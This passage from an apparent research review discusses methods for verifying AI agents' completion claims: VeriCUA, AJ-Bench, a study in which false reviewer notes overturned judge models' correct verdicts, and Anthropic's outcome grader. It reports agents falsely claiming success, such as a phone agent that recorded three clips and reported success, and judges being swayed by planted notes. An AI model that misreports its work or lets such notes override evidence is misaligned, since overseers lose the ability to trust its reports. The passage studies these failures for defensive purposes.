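- It is *unmet* if two separate checks contradict it.
- Otherwise it is *unknown*.

VeriCUA combines the results for the mandatory requirements by the same rule as FinVerify, so a single unknown prevents a pass. Requiring two contradictions makes sense because a single search may have missed a file by looking in the wrong folder. Requiring only one confirmation seems reasonable because a run needs one for every mandatory requirement to pass.

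In one phone task, the agent had to record a single video, but it recorded three clips and reported success. A judge that saw only the final screenshot passed the run, and so did a checking script that a model had written for the task. VeriCUA read the phone's media records and failed the run.

The table compares the three methods. Its false-pass counts are calculated from the published precision and recall, and for AndroidWorld they don't quite match the paper's own false-positive rates.

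| Benchmark | Failed runs | False passes: screenshot judge / script / VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 41 | 6 / 8 / 3 | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 201 | 56 / 52 / 28 | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 129 | 32 / 28 / 7 | 70% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA gave the fewest false passes on all three benchmarks. It may have done better on OSWorld than the table shows, because Sun and colleagues believe the official checker was wrong about 18 or so of the 28 false passes counted there.

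The overall accuracy scores are less informative because they count every abstention as a verdict that the run failed. On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA scored 86.4%, or about 146 of 169 runs. It decided about 108 runs correctly and about 10 incorrectly, and abstained on about 51. About 38 of the abstentions were on runs that had failed, so they counted as correct. A verifier that marked every run as failed would have scored 76%.

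Across the three benchmarks, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion claims, although it ran on the same model as the agents, Gemini 3 Flash. Its performance depended mainly on what it could inspect. On AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of the runs when it could use only the screen and 82% when it could also access files and databases. The added access raised its correct verdicts from 57 to 67 out of 74 without increasing false passes. Switching the verifier to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, added one more correct verdict.

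VeriCUA can run only read commands from a fixed list, and it compares hashes of the stored data before and after its checks. These precautions are useful for any verifier with a command line, since a command can change files even if the editor is blocked. A check took 97 seconds on average, compared with 60 for the script, and used more than twice as many tokens.

### Reading about the work or inspecting it

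VeriCUA's score rose when it could inspect more, but it is only one system. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how access affects ordinary models acting as judges in *AJ-Bench*. They collected 516 recorded runs of 155 tasks involving web searches, files and databases, and office programs. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the recorded actions to rebuild the final state for the judge to inspect. For web searches, the judge could search and open pages itself.

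| Judge | F1, reading only | F1, with tools and access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Both judges gained about 13 points from access. The paper also says that weaker judges with access beat the best judges without it. This was true of DeepSeek-V3.2, but GPT-5 mini with access still scored below Gemini 3 Pro without it. None of these scores is very high. If half the runs deserved a pass, a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 67.

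Access helped most with presentations, by 31 points for GPT-5 mini and 25 for DeepSeek, and least with the Postgres database, by 2 and 6 points respectively. This is probably because the record of a database task already contains many queries and their results as text, while a list of mouse clicks gives little information about how a slide looks.

Allowing more rounds of inspection also raised the scores, but more reasoning didn't reliably raise them. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high.

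### How a reviewer's note overturns correct verdicts

A judge with access to all the evidence can still reach the wrong verdict if someone tells it what to conclude. Companies may do this unintentionally, for example by passing on a label from a cheaper screening model. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B.

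Each judge first assessed a run three times, and the majority result was taken as its verdict. It then assessed the run three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Official checking programs supplied the correct verdicts.

False notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. For Sonnet 4.6, they overturned 18% across all five datasets. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived in a new database, then failed the run because, according to the expert's note, some requirements were unmet. Even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

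False reports of failure misled the judges more than false reports of success on four of the five datasets. On SWE-bench Verified, false reports of success misled them more, leading them to approve bad repairs. An earlier report of success is therefore a particular risk when judging code, where a false pass can put a bug into a product.

The wording and position of the note also mattered:

- A note that asserted a fault moved the judge much more than one that asked it to check for the fault.
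- "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and a domain expert had more influence than an earlier AI judge.
- A note in the judge's instructions, or at the end of its input, had about twice the effect of one in the middle of the recorded run.

The last result suggests that an agent's completion claim, which is also part of the recorded run, may influence a judge less than a reviewer's note does. But the study inserted its own notes and didn't vary what the agents had written.

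Brown and colleagues then had three models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's earlier assessment. In 75% of the cases for Opus 4.7 and 67% for Sonnet 4.6, the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the expert. The two open models more often invented evidence or stopped investigating early. The Claude judges were slightly more likely to change a correct verdict when they took more turns. Difficult runs probably take longer to judge and leave more room for doubt, so the longer investigations may not have caused the changes.

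The most effective remedy was to add a line to the judge's instructions saying that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. This cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion cut it only to 16%.

The warning has a cost, because a note can also be right. When Sonnet's own verdict was wrong, a correct note changed it in 30% of cases without the warning and 12% with it. Let *a* be the share of disagreements between note and judge in which the judge is right. The warning then raises accuracy if

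(18 − 5) × *a* > (30 − 12) × (1 − *a*)

which holds when *a* is above about 58%. For notes from a crude screening model, it probably is. For notes from a careful human reviewer, the warning may do more harm than good. A company can avoid the choice by withholding the note until the judge has given its verdict, and sending any disagreement to a person.

### Four kinds of independence

A second agent can be independent of the first in four ways:

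- *Different context*: it doesn't share the first agent's history.
- *Different model*: it is less likely to misread an instruction in the same way.
- *Different evidence*: it relies on observations that the first agent didn't write or select.
- *Different owner*: the people who set the requirements and run the verifier gain nothing from a pass.

The studies cover these very unevenly:

| Study | Context | Model | Evidence | Owner |
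|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues (robots) | Fresh | Same for Codex | Images the agent had already received | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues (finish gate) | Fresh | Same | Files and records the gate found itself | Not tested |
| Sun and colleagues (VeriCUA) | Fresh | Same, then a stronger one | Compared screen only with screen and stored data | Not tested |
| Shi and colleagues (AJ-Bench) | Fresh | Mostly different | Compared reading with inspecting | Not tested |
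| Brown and colleagues (notes) | Fresh, with or without a note | Compared four judges | Same access with and without a note | Not tested |

The robot study gives the best evidence that a fresh context helps, since the Codex judge had the same model and images as the agent. AJ-Bench and VeriCUA give the best evidence that access to more of the result helps. No study isolates the benefit of a different model. The finish gate would be a good place to test this, because many of its false passes came from misreadings it shared with the main agent. Researchers could replace only the gate's model and count how many of the 68 false passes remain.

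Different ownership is the least studied, and a technical test may not capture it. Suppose a supplier is paid for every task its agent completes and also writes the requirements. Even if a different model with full access to the evidence checked the work, the supplier could make passing easy by leaving out the difficult requirements.

These distinctions also help explain why Advani's judges did little better than chance on customer-service runs. Those judges had a fresh context too, but they could read only the trajectories, whereas the robot judge saw images of the result itself. The metrics also differ. Doubting true successes lowers Advani's AUROC but not the robot study's 70.2% and 80.9%, which are the shares of false claims that the judge caught.

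Advani's judges did poorly even without the agent's closing message, so hiding the completion claim isn't enough. Adding access to the result isn't enough either, since the finish gate could check the result without seeing the claim and still passed most of the imperfect work. A verifier also needs information about what the correct result would be.

### Anthropic's outcome grader

Anthropic's Outcomes feature for developers lets the customer supply that knowledge as a written rubric. According to Anthropic's *Outcomes: agents that verify their own work* (2026), one agent writes a document and a second agent grades it. The grader uses the same model and tools as the writer, but it starts with a fresh context and can't see the writer's reasoning. If the document fails, the writer gets a list of faults and revises the document, up to a limit the customer sets.

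In Anthropic's example, the document is a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The grader opens every cited web page, searches for the quoted words, and decides whether they support the claim. The rubric also lists seven topics and the criteria for covering each one.

The grader rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for demand charges, which are fees based on a charging station's peak power use, and because it took the net loss of the charging company EVgo from a news article. The rubric required an annual or quarterly report filed with the US securities regulator. The grader rejected the second draft because it cited a press release on the regulator's website instead of one of those reports. The grader passed the third draft about 13 minutes after the start.

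Anthropic warns that a vague rubric usually produces a grader that approves everything. For example, if a rubric requires only that a brief cover demand charges, a paragraph that mentions them is enough to pass. Requiring a dollar figure or a share of operating costs makes the grader look for one.

The grader gathers its own evidence about the quotes, but the writer chooses which pages to cite, so a writer that left out every study with inconvenient results could still get full marks for its citations. The rubric requires one skeptical source, which reduces this problem a little.

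The example also appears to contain a false pass. The rubric requires EVgo's result from its *most recent* annual or quarterly report, and the accepted brief gives the loss for 2024. The run's log is dated May 2026, and the company should have filed its 2025 report by then. The grader checked what kind of document the writer had cited but apparently not whether a newer one existed. It would probably have caught the error if it had been instructed to open the company's list of filings and compare the dates.
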